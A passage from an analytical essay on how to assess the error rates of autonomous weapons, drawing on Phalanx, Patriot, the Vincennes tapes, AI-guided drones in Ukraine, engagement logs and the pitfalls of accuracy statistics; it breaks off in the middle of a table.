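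Cummings (2026), writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, draws a more worried lesson from driverless cars. She expects AI in weapons to have the same faults, including poor handling of uncertainty and hidden failure modes that only real-world testing reveals. She thinks relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights. She considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons because it is unpredictable and cannot reliably check itself. But she opposes outright bans and wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on common test methods. Waymo's experience supports her view that testing on real roads is necessary, although it also shows that a system with such weaknesses can become safer than human drivers. Testing weapons on a range, however, reveals less about how they would perform in war than testing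 cars in a quiet suburb reveals about how they would perform in a busy city.

Sofia and colleagues are more optimistic in their August 2026 white paper. They argue that civil industries have developed much of what defence needs, often under equally demanding requirements for dependability. In their view, engineers must still work out what to add to make these methods trustworthy against an adversary. They rely heavily on simulation to find problems early, which is compatible with Cummings's warning as long as other tests follow. Their institute, fortiss, offers itself as a partner for this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even on their timetable, engineers would not test the whole process under realistic operational conditions until 2029–2030.

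None of these three documents specifies an acceptable error rate, the number of test attacks, or how hard the testers playing the enemy must try. JSP 936 leaves those decisions to the person responsible for the risk, who will usually also want the weapon.

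## The record of autonomous weapons already in use

Some weapons, such as the Phalanx gun that American warships have carried since 1980, have been firing without a human decision for decades, so their record in use is possible evidence alongside tests and certificates. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that armies already know from use how such weapons perform. In combat, the weapons face a real enemy who wants them to fail, which no test range can supply. Their record also avoids the circle of needing evidence before use and use to get evidence, because the first use happened long ago. If these weapons often hit the wrong thing, the sailors and soldiers around them would be among the first to suffer and would have stopped switching them on.

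Waymo uses its cars' record to argue for them, and succeeds because it can state how far they have driven and how often they have crashed. Making the same argument for an autonomous weapon would require knowing how often it has fired, at what, and how often it was wrong.

The United Nations experts define a weapon as autonomous if no person approves the particular target, however simple its software is. M.L. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that air defences such as Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome are mainly automated, meaning that they follow clear rules about unambiguous data. She adds that their accuracy is disputed. Her distinction between automated and autonomous weapons matters more when someone uses the record of a simple weapon to predict how a complicated one will behave.

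### Ship guns, radar seekers and tank defences

The radar on a Phalanx gun measures how fast an object is moving and whether it is heading for the ship. In automatic mode, the gun fires at anything that meets its criteria. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a person has little time to approve the shot.

The Phalanx gun has rarely had to shoot down a missile in combat. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. In 1987, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was not in automatic mode when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

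Most known accidents happened in exercises. In 1983, a Phalanx on the USS Antrim destroyed a target drone, but the wreckage hit the ship and killed a civilian instructor. In 1989, the USS El Paso's gun shot down a drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. During the 1991 Gulf War, the USS Jarrett's gun fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and hit the battleship Missouri behind it. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target, because an officer had given the firing order too early. Both crew members survived.

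In the Iwo Jima accident, the gun fired at something that met its criteria. Those criteria did not account for what was behind the target, so even a gun that recognises threats perfectly could kill someone on another ship.

The US Army uses a version of Phalanx on land to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases. The Army has credited it with more than 375 interceptions and no friendly fire. That is a respectable record, but soldiers can set the gun to wait for their approval, and the total does not separate those firings from automatic ones.

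Radar-seeking loitering munitions are closer to the weapons that people worry about, because they search for targets. The best known is Harpy, a small Israeli drone that entered service around 1990 and has been bought by several countries. Its crew loads the signals of enemy radars and launches it towards an area, where it circles for a couple of hours or more and dives into any radar that matches. Neither the manufacturer nor the buyers appear to have published a count of its attacks in combat or of its mistakes, so its decades in service provide very little evidence about its error rate.

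The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals, though a pilot usually picks the radar before firing. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, one flew into Bulgaria and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, without hurting anyone. Even a seeker that distinguishes military radars well can lose the signal, and it cannot detect whether the radar is beside a hospital.

Active protection systems defend a single vehicle. Israel's Trophy, which first stopped an attack in combat in 2011, uses radar to detect rockets and missiles heading for a tank and fires bursts of metal pellets at them. According to Israeli accounts of the 2014 Gaza war, Trophy protected every tank that carried it. Counts of its interceptions in that war differ, and they come from the army and the manufacturer. The main danger to other people is standing too close when it fires. Measuring that danger would require knowing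 how often it fired near people, including false alarms, as well as how many tanks it saved.

### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented failures of an automated weapon involve Patriot, an American air defence system with a radar, a control van and several missile launchers. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. The crew can approve each shot, or switch the system to an automatic mode in which it fires unless they stop it.

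On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired.

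The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because engineers had based them on the many types worldwide rather than those Iraq might have had. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them hesitate. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed.

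People decided to fire at the Tornado, but they relied on the software's classification. People had less control over the next shootdown. On 2 April, Patriots fired at a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. American investigators found that the system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had tried to keep more control by holding launchers on standby. In *Army of None*, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that an officer who saw an apparent missile approaching ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

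Between these two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting in the war, eight with confirmed success and one with probable success. This was a much clearer result than Patriot's disputed one in 1991. The board attributed the friendly fire to poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation in which crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

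Patriot's designers expected heavy missile attacks that would leave crews no time to think, and an automatic procedure made sense for that kind of war. In 2003, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. This was a large distribution shift, although the enemy did little to cause it. With so many flights, even a very small chance of misclassifying each aircraft was enough to kill three airmen.

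Advocates and critics of Patriot could quote very different error rates, both accurate, depending on whether they divide by engagements or by observations of friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of those 11 engagements were mistakes. But the board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and two shootdowns in a million observations would be an error rate of 0.0002%. The first figure measures how far to trust Patriot once it has fired, and the second measures how much danger a passing pilot was in.

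Neither shootdown was legally a wrongful engagement, because humanitarian law does not protect an attacker's own pilots from being mistaken for the enemy, but the same mistake could kill passengers in an airliner. Friendly fire is also easier to count than wrongful engagements. An air force knows which of its aircraft failed to return and has every reason to find out why, but nobody keeps an equally reliable list of the foreign civilians its weapons have killed.

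### Air defences in the war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 produced more accidents, but none was clearly caused by an automatic mode. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which might suggest a Patriot or another missile battery.

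A day later, people familiar with the incident suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible and said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival pointed to heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. If a Kuwaiti F/A-18 did shoot them down, a human pilot misidentified the aircraft, and any comparison should count the incident as a human error. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service count all three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, but this does little to show how they were shot down.

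On 9 March, an explosion damaged homes in the Mahazza neighbourhood of Bahrain and injured 32 people. The American military said an Iranian drone had struck the area and denied reports that a Patriot missile had hit it by mistake. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated Patriot launched a missile that exploded low over the houses. They relied on a video of the launch, the pattern of damage and the absence of drone debris.

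On 21 March, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved but said it had intercepted an Iranian drone and saved lives, as ARY News' *Iran war* (2026) reports. Neither government had provided evidence of a drone, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bahrain Blast Linked to Likely US-Run Patriot Missile*. If there was a drone, the Patriot system chose the right target and the harm came from where the missile exploded. If there wasn't, the system may have fired at nothing, or the missile may have gone astray after being fired at something else. Video and rubble cannot show whether a person or the software decided to fire.

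A list of Patriot accidents compiled on 10 March would have omitted this one, and a list compiled months later might have too if nobody had filmed the launch.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Defensive systems mostly fire at things flying towards them. AI-guided drones in Ukraine look for vehicles, buildings and people on the ground, so their record should be more relevant to the performance objection. But most of them still attack a target that a person has chosen. The software takes over for the last stretch of the flight, where jamming often cuts the link to the operator.

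The most frequently quoted figure is about this kind of drone. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The claim is plausible, since a drone that can steer itself no longer crashes when it loses its signal. But it comes from a field where developers want to sell drones and officers want to encourage funders, and nobody has published the underlying list of flights. The figure also measures only how well the software steers toward targets that people chose.

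Reports of drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. In 2021, a United Nations report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed that it had killed anyone. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a combat test of ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator" mode. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed and dates it to around the middle of 2024, about two years before Kokhanovskyy's account.

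The accounts also differ on why nobody was controlling the drones. Homeland Security News Wire relays that they lost their communications link and then relied on AI, which could mean that jamming forced the software to take over. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report based on New Scientist's, describes a deliberate choice. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to full autonomy. The operators could not see video or intervene. They had instructed the drones to destroy whatever the recognition software found in a set area.

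There was no recording of the attack. Afterwards, people flew other drones over the area to look for the results and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted by Tom's Hardware. He is a first-hand source, but his company made the drones, so he has an interest in how well they appear to work.

Even if every detail is true, the test provides almost no evidence about wrongful engagements. Whoever chose the area had in effect decided that everything in it was a target, and the drones did not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The inspection could find people the drones had killed, but not what the software had detected just before, such as a soldier with his hands up. Ten drones are also too few to estimate an error rate.

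Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had not used the technology widely because its defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing a looser rule with companies. British officials are also considering whether to stop requiring humans to choose targets. According to Semafor, one told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This argument from necessity would apply however poor a weapon's record was.

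### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that AI had guided it to its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relay the same New York Times investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. The newspaper's sources were mostly Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and people who had examined wreckage.

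Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* gives the most useful account of the Ukrainian specialists' reasoning. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but that alone would not prove they chose targets, because a drone can follow a route programmed in advance. The specialists found stronger evidence on an unencrypted computer module, which held code and photographs of the terrain. They concluded that developers had trained the software to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. Reporters also saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, each with a small Nvidia computer inside.

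This is fairly good evidence that Russia is testing such drones, though it comes from one side in the war. Bondar said that if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI.

It is harder to say what mistake, if any, the machine made. Russian operators had sent the drone to that petrol station. The software was probably looking for the propane tanks, but the drone hit the wall of the building next door. It may have mistaken the wall for a tank, or recognised the tank and missed it. Only the first would be an error in choosing a target. If the petrol station was not a lawful target, people had made the wrongful choice before the software made any. Software that recognised targets perfectly would then have hit the tanks, perhaps killing more people.

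The deaths show that an autonomous weapon can kill civilians, but not whether such drones do so more often than piloted ones, which have also killed many civilians in Ukraine. Comparing the two would require knowing how many of the experimental drones Russia has launched and what each of them hit.

### Hit rates and accident lists

A hit rate is the share of attacks in which a weapon strikes what it was aimed at, so it doesn't measure whether the weapon should have been aimed there. In 1999, an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. The bombs struck the coordinates they were given, so the attack would count as a hit.

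Cummings writes that the Tomahawk cruise missile is far more accurate than a pilot against buildings and bridges, and that such weapons make mistakes only when a person enters the wrong information or picks the wrong target. She may well be right about accuracy. But people choose a Tomahawk's target before launch, and she attributes to them the errors that matter for distinction. If software chose the target, those errors would be the weapon's.

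Better guidance can increase the harm from choosing the wrong target. Suppose that 4 in every 100 drones aim at a civilian van by mistake and the other 96 aim at military vehicles. If 15% of drones hit what they aim at, 100 drones will hit about 14 military vehicles and fewer than one van. If 75% do, they will hit 72 military vehicles and three vans. Vans are 4% of the hits in both cases, but the more accurate drones hit five times as many. An army that stopped after hitting 72 military vehicles would hit three vans with either drone, though it would need 500 of the less accurate drones. So a higher hit rate endangers more civilians only if the army keeps launching as many drones as before.

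Accident lists record errors but not how often errors could have occurred. Phalanx guns were involved in accidents in 1983, 1989, 1991 and 1996. If the guns fired at 400 objects in those years, four accidents would be 1% of firings, and if they fired at 40,000, it would be 0.01%. Navies don't publish the total, which would consist mainly of practice targets. It would also omit the airliners and fishing boats that the guns tracked but didn't fire at, which are the best evidence that the guns hold fire when they should.

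Lists of human mistakes also omit the total number of decisions people made. In 1994, two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind it. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet that was about to land on its carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The 1994 mistake alone killed more than eight times as many people as Patriot did in 2003, but pilots have identified other aircraft far more often than Patriot has, so the death counts don't show that Patriot is safer.

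A weapon's accident record also depends on when its crew switches it on. If sailors turn off automatic mode whenever friendly aircraft are near, the gun may have few accidents because it is rarely on when it could cause one. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the record reflects the sailors' decisions as well as the gun's performance, and it would not carry over to a navy that left automatic mode on all day.

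### Missiles at sea and people in towns

Phalanx can distinguish a missile from almost everything else at sea by the missile's speed and direction. No measurement that simple distinguishes a fighter from a civilian. Shooting down a thousand more missiles would therefore increase confidence in this rule without testing any of the software a drone would need to choose targets in a town.

An autonomous weapon would also have more chances to hit the wrong target in a town, where there are always many civilians. Few civilian objects fly low and fast towards a warship, so a ship's gun with a mediocre rule for choosing targets might still rarely hit a civilian object. Patriot's trouble in 2003 began when many friendly aircraft were flying in its area.

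An enemy also has more trouble hiding from a ship's defensive gun than from an autonomous weapon in a town. However well its makers disguise it, an anti-ship missile must eventually fly at the ship, and the gun is designed to detect that approach. A fighter in a town doesn't have to do anything so distinctive until he shoots.

The record is quite useful for judging these weapons in their narrow roles. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres reaches a tank in about half a second, which is roughly how long Cummings says a person takes to notice a threat and react. No soldier could intercept it in time, so without Trophy a tank crew would have no such defence. Trophy should therefore be judged by whether it saves more people than its fragments hurt. Combat reports from Israel make it likely that it does, though the exact numbers are in doubt.

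There is also reasonable evidence that Phalanx rarely mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile when crews use it as they have so far, although nobody can calculate its error rate. Navies have carried it on hundreds of ships for more than 40 years, and as far as anyone knows, it has never shot down an airliner. Such an accident would be very hard to hide, as it was when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Crews can also learn from the known accidents what to watch for, mainly friendly ships behind the target and falling wreckage.

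AI-guided drones could build up a similar record in a role such as attacking armoured vehicles along a stretch of front that civilians have left. Ukraine and Russia probably launch enough drones for this. But an army that ran ten more tests like Kokhanovskyy's, with no video and only a search for bodies and wreckage afterwards, would know hardly more about wrongful engagements than it did after the first.

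## Engagement logs and sensor recordings

Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters could have recorded their attack but did not. A drone that chooses its own targets has to take images and give each object a score, and it can store both. A soldier who shoots a farmer leaves only his own account and perhaps those of witnesses. Some supporters of autonomous weapons therefore argue that machines will be easier to check than soldiers.

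The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, lists possible benefits of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. One is that well-designed weapons could allow "detailed auditing of the decisions and actions of operators" and their commanders. Arkin similarly argued that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor them and report any crimes.

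The Commission describes an audit of people. An auditor can tell from a few entries whether a commander sent a drone to the wrong area, but needs much more to tell how often the drone chooses the wrong target.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose that a drone searching a road for tanks attacks a farm truck. An engagement log could help an investigator in several ways:

| Entry in the log | What an investigator can find out from it |
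|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether the truck was clearly visible, and whether the software overlooked anyone beside it |
| Time and position | Whether the drone was inside its permitted area, and which other recordings cover the same moment |
| Software version and threshold | Whether earlier test results apply to this attack |
| Scores at each stage | Whether the software mistook the truck for a tank, or recognised it and attacked anyway |
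| Rejected targets | How many other objects the drone could have attacked by mistake |
| Operator inputs | Whether a person set the wrong area or target type, or tried to stop the attack |

Records of rejected targets are especially valuable because armies don't count the vehicles and people that soldiers decide not to shoot. A drone's software could count the targets it rejects automatically, but the count would leave out anything it never detected. If the software missed a child beside a truck, there would be no score for the child, and the mistake would be visible only in the raw images.

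*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends that the Pentagon require nearly all autonomous systems to have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", including a recorder and secure ways to transmit and store the data. It favors automatic recording because human observers leave out too much. For example, a tester might write "truck on a road at dusk" about two scenes that look the same to him but get different scores from the software.

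They say the system must at least record its inputs and actions, and they also want it to record the data passed between parts of its software. Engineers can then work backwards from a mistake, changing one recorded value at a time, until they find where the mistake began. In a single large neural network, it's much less clear which internal values are worth saving.

Porter and colleagues want engineers to examine successful decisions too, since a bad decision can turn out well by luck. They recommend recording a lot during early testing and less once engineers know which values matter, while still being able to record other values after an accident. They also want the Pentagon to secure the rights to the data, because manufacturers' proprietary claims have prevented testers from seeing how several systems make decisions.

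An investigator who suspects a crime also needs a record of what the commander was told about the weapon. In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, Massingham and McKenzie explain that the International Criminal Court generally can't convict a commander for recklessness. Prosecutors have to show that he intended the unlawful result or knew that it was virtually certain. An engagement log may show that he sent a drone to a busy road, but not whether anyone had told him that it confused trucks with tanks. Massingham and McKenzie therefore want armies to document what they tell commanders about a weapon's reliability and give investigators access to those records.

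### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

The USS Vincennes case shows how much recorded data can add to what a crew remembers. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They shot it down about seven minutes after first detecting it on radar, killing all 290 people on board.

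The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, had recorded the flight on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and a naval laboratory in Virginia extracted the data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the tapes with what the crew said:

| | Crew members' accounts | Ship's tapes |
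|---|---|---|
| Altitude around launch | 6,000–10,000 feet | About 12,950 feet |
| Vertical movement | Descending | Climbing throughout |
| Speed | As high as 450 knots | About 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code used by Iranian F-14s | A civilian code only |

Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get the number out of his mind. Fogarty found that the figure a supervisor remembered was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

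The tapes also helped to explain the military code. Soon after the airliner took off, the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft selected it on his display, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied, and that the sailor had wrongly attributed its code to the airliner. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, accepted that this was plausible but said nobody could verify where the signal came from.

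A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that some of the crew reported a descent because they expected an attack by an F-14 and unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit that expectation.

These mistakes had already reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with the first account from Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was flying slower than that, climbing, and inside the corridor. The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also remembered it climbing, so without the tapes the inquiry would have had to choose between two crews' memories.

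This is good evidence that recordings can correct what people remember after a fight. But the tapes recorded a decision that people made, so an army can get this benefit without autonomous weapons.

The tapes were also incomplete. Engineers could not extract what the captain, Will Rogers, and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles, and no one could tell from the data why Rogers fired. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Crist thought the last false report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive.

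The tapes didn't show that Flight 655 was an airliner. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell how big an aircraft was, and military aircraft can transmit civilian codes too. People knew what the Vincennes had hit because an airliner was overdue in Dubai and there were bodies and wreckage in the sea. Farm trucks have no timetable, so an overdue arrival wouldn't reveal that a weapon had hit one by mistake.

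### Why many attacks would leave no usable log

Many attack drones explode when they hit their target, which usually destroys the memory inside. A drone can transmit its log before impact, but jamming may block the transmission, and jamming is often the reason the drone is choosing its own target. Attacks in which a drone chose its own target are therefore the least likely to leave a log.

The missing logs can also bias the error rate. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, of which 400 keep their link and 600 lose it. Those that keep it make wrongful engagements in 1% of attacks and the others in 4%, perhaps because troops who jam drones also use more decoys. The true rate is then 2.8%, but the army would calculate 1% from the logs it receives.

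An army could add a recorder strong enough to survive the explosion, which would make the weapon heavier and more expensive, or send a second drone to film the attack. An enemy can also recover a recorder that survives, as happened with the unencrypted Russian module that Ukrainian specialists examined after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Porter and colleagues warn that an adversary who can read such data may be able to partly reverse-engineer the system. An adversary who can change the data may be able to corrupt the system's training or evaluation.

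Even a drone that returns may not have saved all its sensor data. An ordinary high-definition camera produces about 670 gigabytes of uncompressed video an hour, so engineers will compress the video, save only parts of it, or both. Compression can remove small details that affected the software's score. If the drone saves only the last ten seconds before each attack, its log will not include the targets it rejected, and may not show civilians who walked behind a targeted truck a minute earlier.

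The army that owns the weapon usually decides what data to save, how long to keep it and who may inspect it. The Commission thinks states are unlikely to let foreign inspectors see their weapons' code.

### What the sensor recorded and who was there

Even a complete log that everyone could read can't show whether the target was a fighter, which is the most important fact. It can show that the drone's camera recorded a man carrying a long object and that the software gave him a score of 0.93 as a fighter, but he may still have been a civilian.

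People have the same problem with their own recordings. In August 2021, American forces watched a white car in Kabul by drone for about eight hours, decided that its driver was a terrorist loading explosives, and killed him and nine other civilians. The driver worked for an aid group. Security camera footage from his office showed him filling containers with water, and reporters established who he was by interviewing his colleagues and relatives. The military lacked the information it needed to interpret its hours of video of him.

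An investigator who judges attacks only from the weapon's images will often repeat the weapon's mistakes. If the software classified a metal tube as a rifle because the picture was blurred, the investigator may mistake it for a rifle too. Evidence of what was really there must come from another source, such as a visit to the site, hospital records or the victim's family.

Even then investigators will make mistakes. They may miss wrongful engagements because nobody survived to tell them what happened. They may also misjudge a lawful attack as wrongful, for instance because someone took a dead fighter's rifle before they arrived. If *p* is the true rate of wrongful engagements, *s* is the share of them that investigators detect, and *f* is the share of lawful attacks they misjudge, the rate they report will be:

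apparent rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that investigators detect half of wrongful attacks and mistake 2% of lawful attacks for wrongful ones. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time carries out 100 wrongful attacks in 10,000. The investigators find 50 of them and misjudge 198 of the 9,900 lawful attacks, so the machine's apparent error rate is about 2.5%. Soldiers who are wrong 2% of the time carry out 200 wrongful attacks in 10,000. The investigators find 100 of them and misjudge 196 of the 9,800 lawful attacks, so the soldiers' apparent error rate is about 3.0%.

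The soldiers make twice as many mistakes as the machine but appear to make only about a fifth more, because the investigators are sometimes wrong. Showing that the machine is better therefore takes about 18,000 attacks in each group, compared with about 2,300 if the investigators were always right.

Logs for the machine alone can make the comparison worse. Suppose they help investigators detect 90% of its wrongful engagements, while they still detect only half of the soldiers':

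| | True rate | Wrongful engagements detected | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Machine without logs | 1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Machine with logs | 1% | 90% | 2.9% |

The machine now looks almost as error-prone as the soldiers, who actually make mistakes twice as often. If investigators detected all its mistakes, it would look very slightly worse than the soldiers. An army that trusted its machine would then have a reason to keep poorer logs.

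The bias can also favour the machine. If investigators trusted its images and scores too much, they might detect only 10% of its wrongful attacks. A machine that was wrong 2% of the time, as often as the soldiers, would then appear to be wrong 2.2% of the time, and the soldiers 3.0%. Good logs might also help investigators clear lawful attacks. If they misjudged only 0.5% of the machine's lawful attacks and detected 90% of its wrongful ones, the better machine would appear to be wrong 1.4% of the time, about half the soldiers' apparent rate.

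Investigators who know how often they are wrong can correct for it by turning the formula round:

*p* = (apparent rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the soldiers, this gives (2.96 − 2) / (50 − 2), or 2%. But a small error in *f* changes the answer greatly. If the investigators believe that they misjudge 2.5% of lawful attacks when the real figure is 2%, they will calculate the soldiers' rate as just under 1%, about half its true value. To measure *s* and *f*, they would have to choose some attacks at random and investigate those much more thoroughly. A thousand of the machine's attacks would include only about ten wrongful ones, which is too few to measure *s* precisely.

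### Replaying old engagements

Logs are more immediately useful for checking a new version of the software. In replay testing, engineers run the recorded sensor data from past engagements through the new version and see whether it makes the same decisions. They can repeat the test on the same data any number of times, which wouldn't work with a soldier, who would remember the engagement.

Engineers should start by replaying the data through the old version of the software. If that version doesn't repeat the decision in the log, the log may be incomplete or altered, or the software may depend on something nobody recorded, such as the exact timing of its inputs.

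Replay also reduces the amount of ground truth investigators need. Suppose the old and new versions agree about 9,900 of 10,000 recorded objects. To find out which version makes fewer mistakes, investigators need the truth about only the other 100. If the new version is right about 70 of them and the old one about 30, the new version makes 40 fewer mistakes in 10,000. The new version could still be wrong about many of the 9,900, so the result doesn't show that it chooses targets as well as soldiers do. Investigators would also have to count wrongful attacks separately from failures to attack tanks.

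This works only if the drone saved recordings of the objects it rejected. If it recorded only its attacks, engineers could learn that the new version no longer attacks a certain farm truck, but not that it would attack a school bus the old version passed over.

A replay also can't show what the new version would have seen if it had flown closer or waited for a man to turn round, because the recording contains only what the first drone saw. If the army has since fitted a different camera, the old images may not resemble what the new software will receive.

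Porter and colleagues suggest a way to collect evidence without attacking. A system already used for a less risky task would record what it would have done with powers it doesn't yet have. For example, an aircraft approved only for reconnaissance could record which vehicles it would have attacked. Because the vehicles are not actually attacked, someone may be able to find out what they were carrying. But the record would not show how people and vehicles respond once attacks begin.

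### Recording soldiers as well

Armies can reduce the difference in evidence by recording soldiers too. In 2011, a British marine, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Afghan insurgent, and another marine's helmet camera recorded the killing. Civilian police found the video on a marine's laptop the following year. A court martial convicted Blackman of murder, and an appeal court later reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Without the video, the killing would probably have remained unknown. But the police found it by chance, and soldiers who expect investigators to watch their videos may switch off their cameras or delete the files.

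A body camera doesn't record exactly what a soldier perceives. He may notice someone outside its view, or fail to notice a child who is plainly visible in the video. This difference matters to an investigator who wants to know why he fired, but less to one who only needs to know whom he shot in order to count wrongful engagements.

The fairest comparison is probably between autonomous and piloted drones with the same camera. Pilots choose targets from video that their control stations can save, so investigators could have nearly the same images for both. They could remove anything that revealed whether a pilot or a machine chose the target, mix the cases together and judge them all by the same rules. The army would have to supply recordings of every attack, since the clips that units in Ukraine choose to publish mostly show hits. Investigators would also need recordings from autonomous drones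 that had lost their link, or they would be comparing all the pilots' attacks with only the machines' easier ones.

Infantry are much harder to compare with autonomous weapons. A soldier walking through a town may decide in a second not to shoot a man in a doorway, and nobody watching his body camera footage could tell that he had considered it. An army could count the people its soldiers shot and investigate who they were, but it would have no equivalent of the machine's list of rejected targets.

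## Accuracy claims made under wartime secrecy

An army at war rarely lets outsiders see its recordings. The public usually gets only a figure, such as "90% accurate", from an official, a manufacturer or an unnamed source. Drone makers' hit rates are figures of this kind. To check one, an outsider would need to know:

- which mistake it counts, such as attacking a civilian or missing a tank
- the denominator, which might be all attacks, everyone the software examined or only the people it flagged
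- how the checkers chose the cases they looked at
- how they established the truth about each case
- which place, period, enemy and software version the figure covers
- who the checkers were, and whether they had an interest in the result

### What "90% accurate" can mean

In a hypothetical example, software searches a population of 1,000,000 adults for 30,000 fighters. It correctly classifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of everyone else. It therefore flags 27,000 fighters and 97,000 of the other 970,000 people, so only about 22% of the people it flags are fighters.

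"90% accurate" could also mean that 90% of the people the software flags are fighters. If it found the same 27,000 fighters, it would then flag only 3,000 other people:

| | Right about 90% of each group | Right about 90% of those it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 27,000 |
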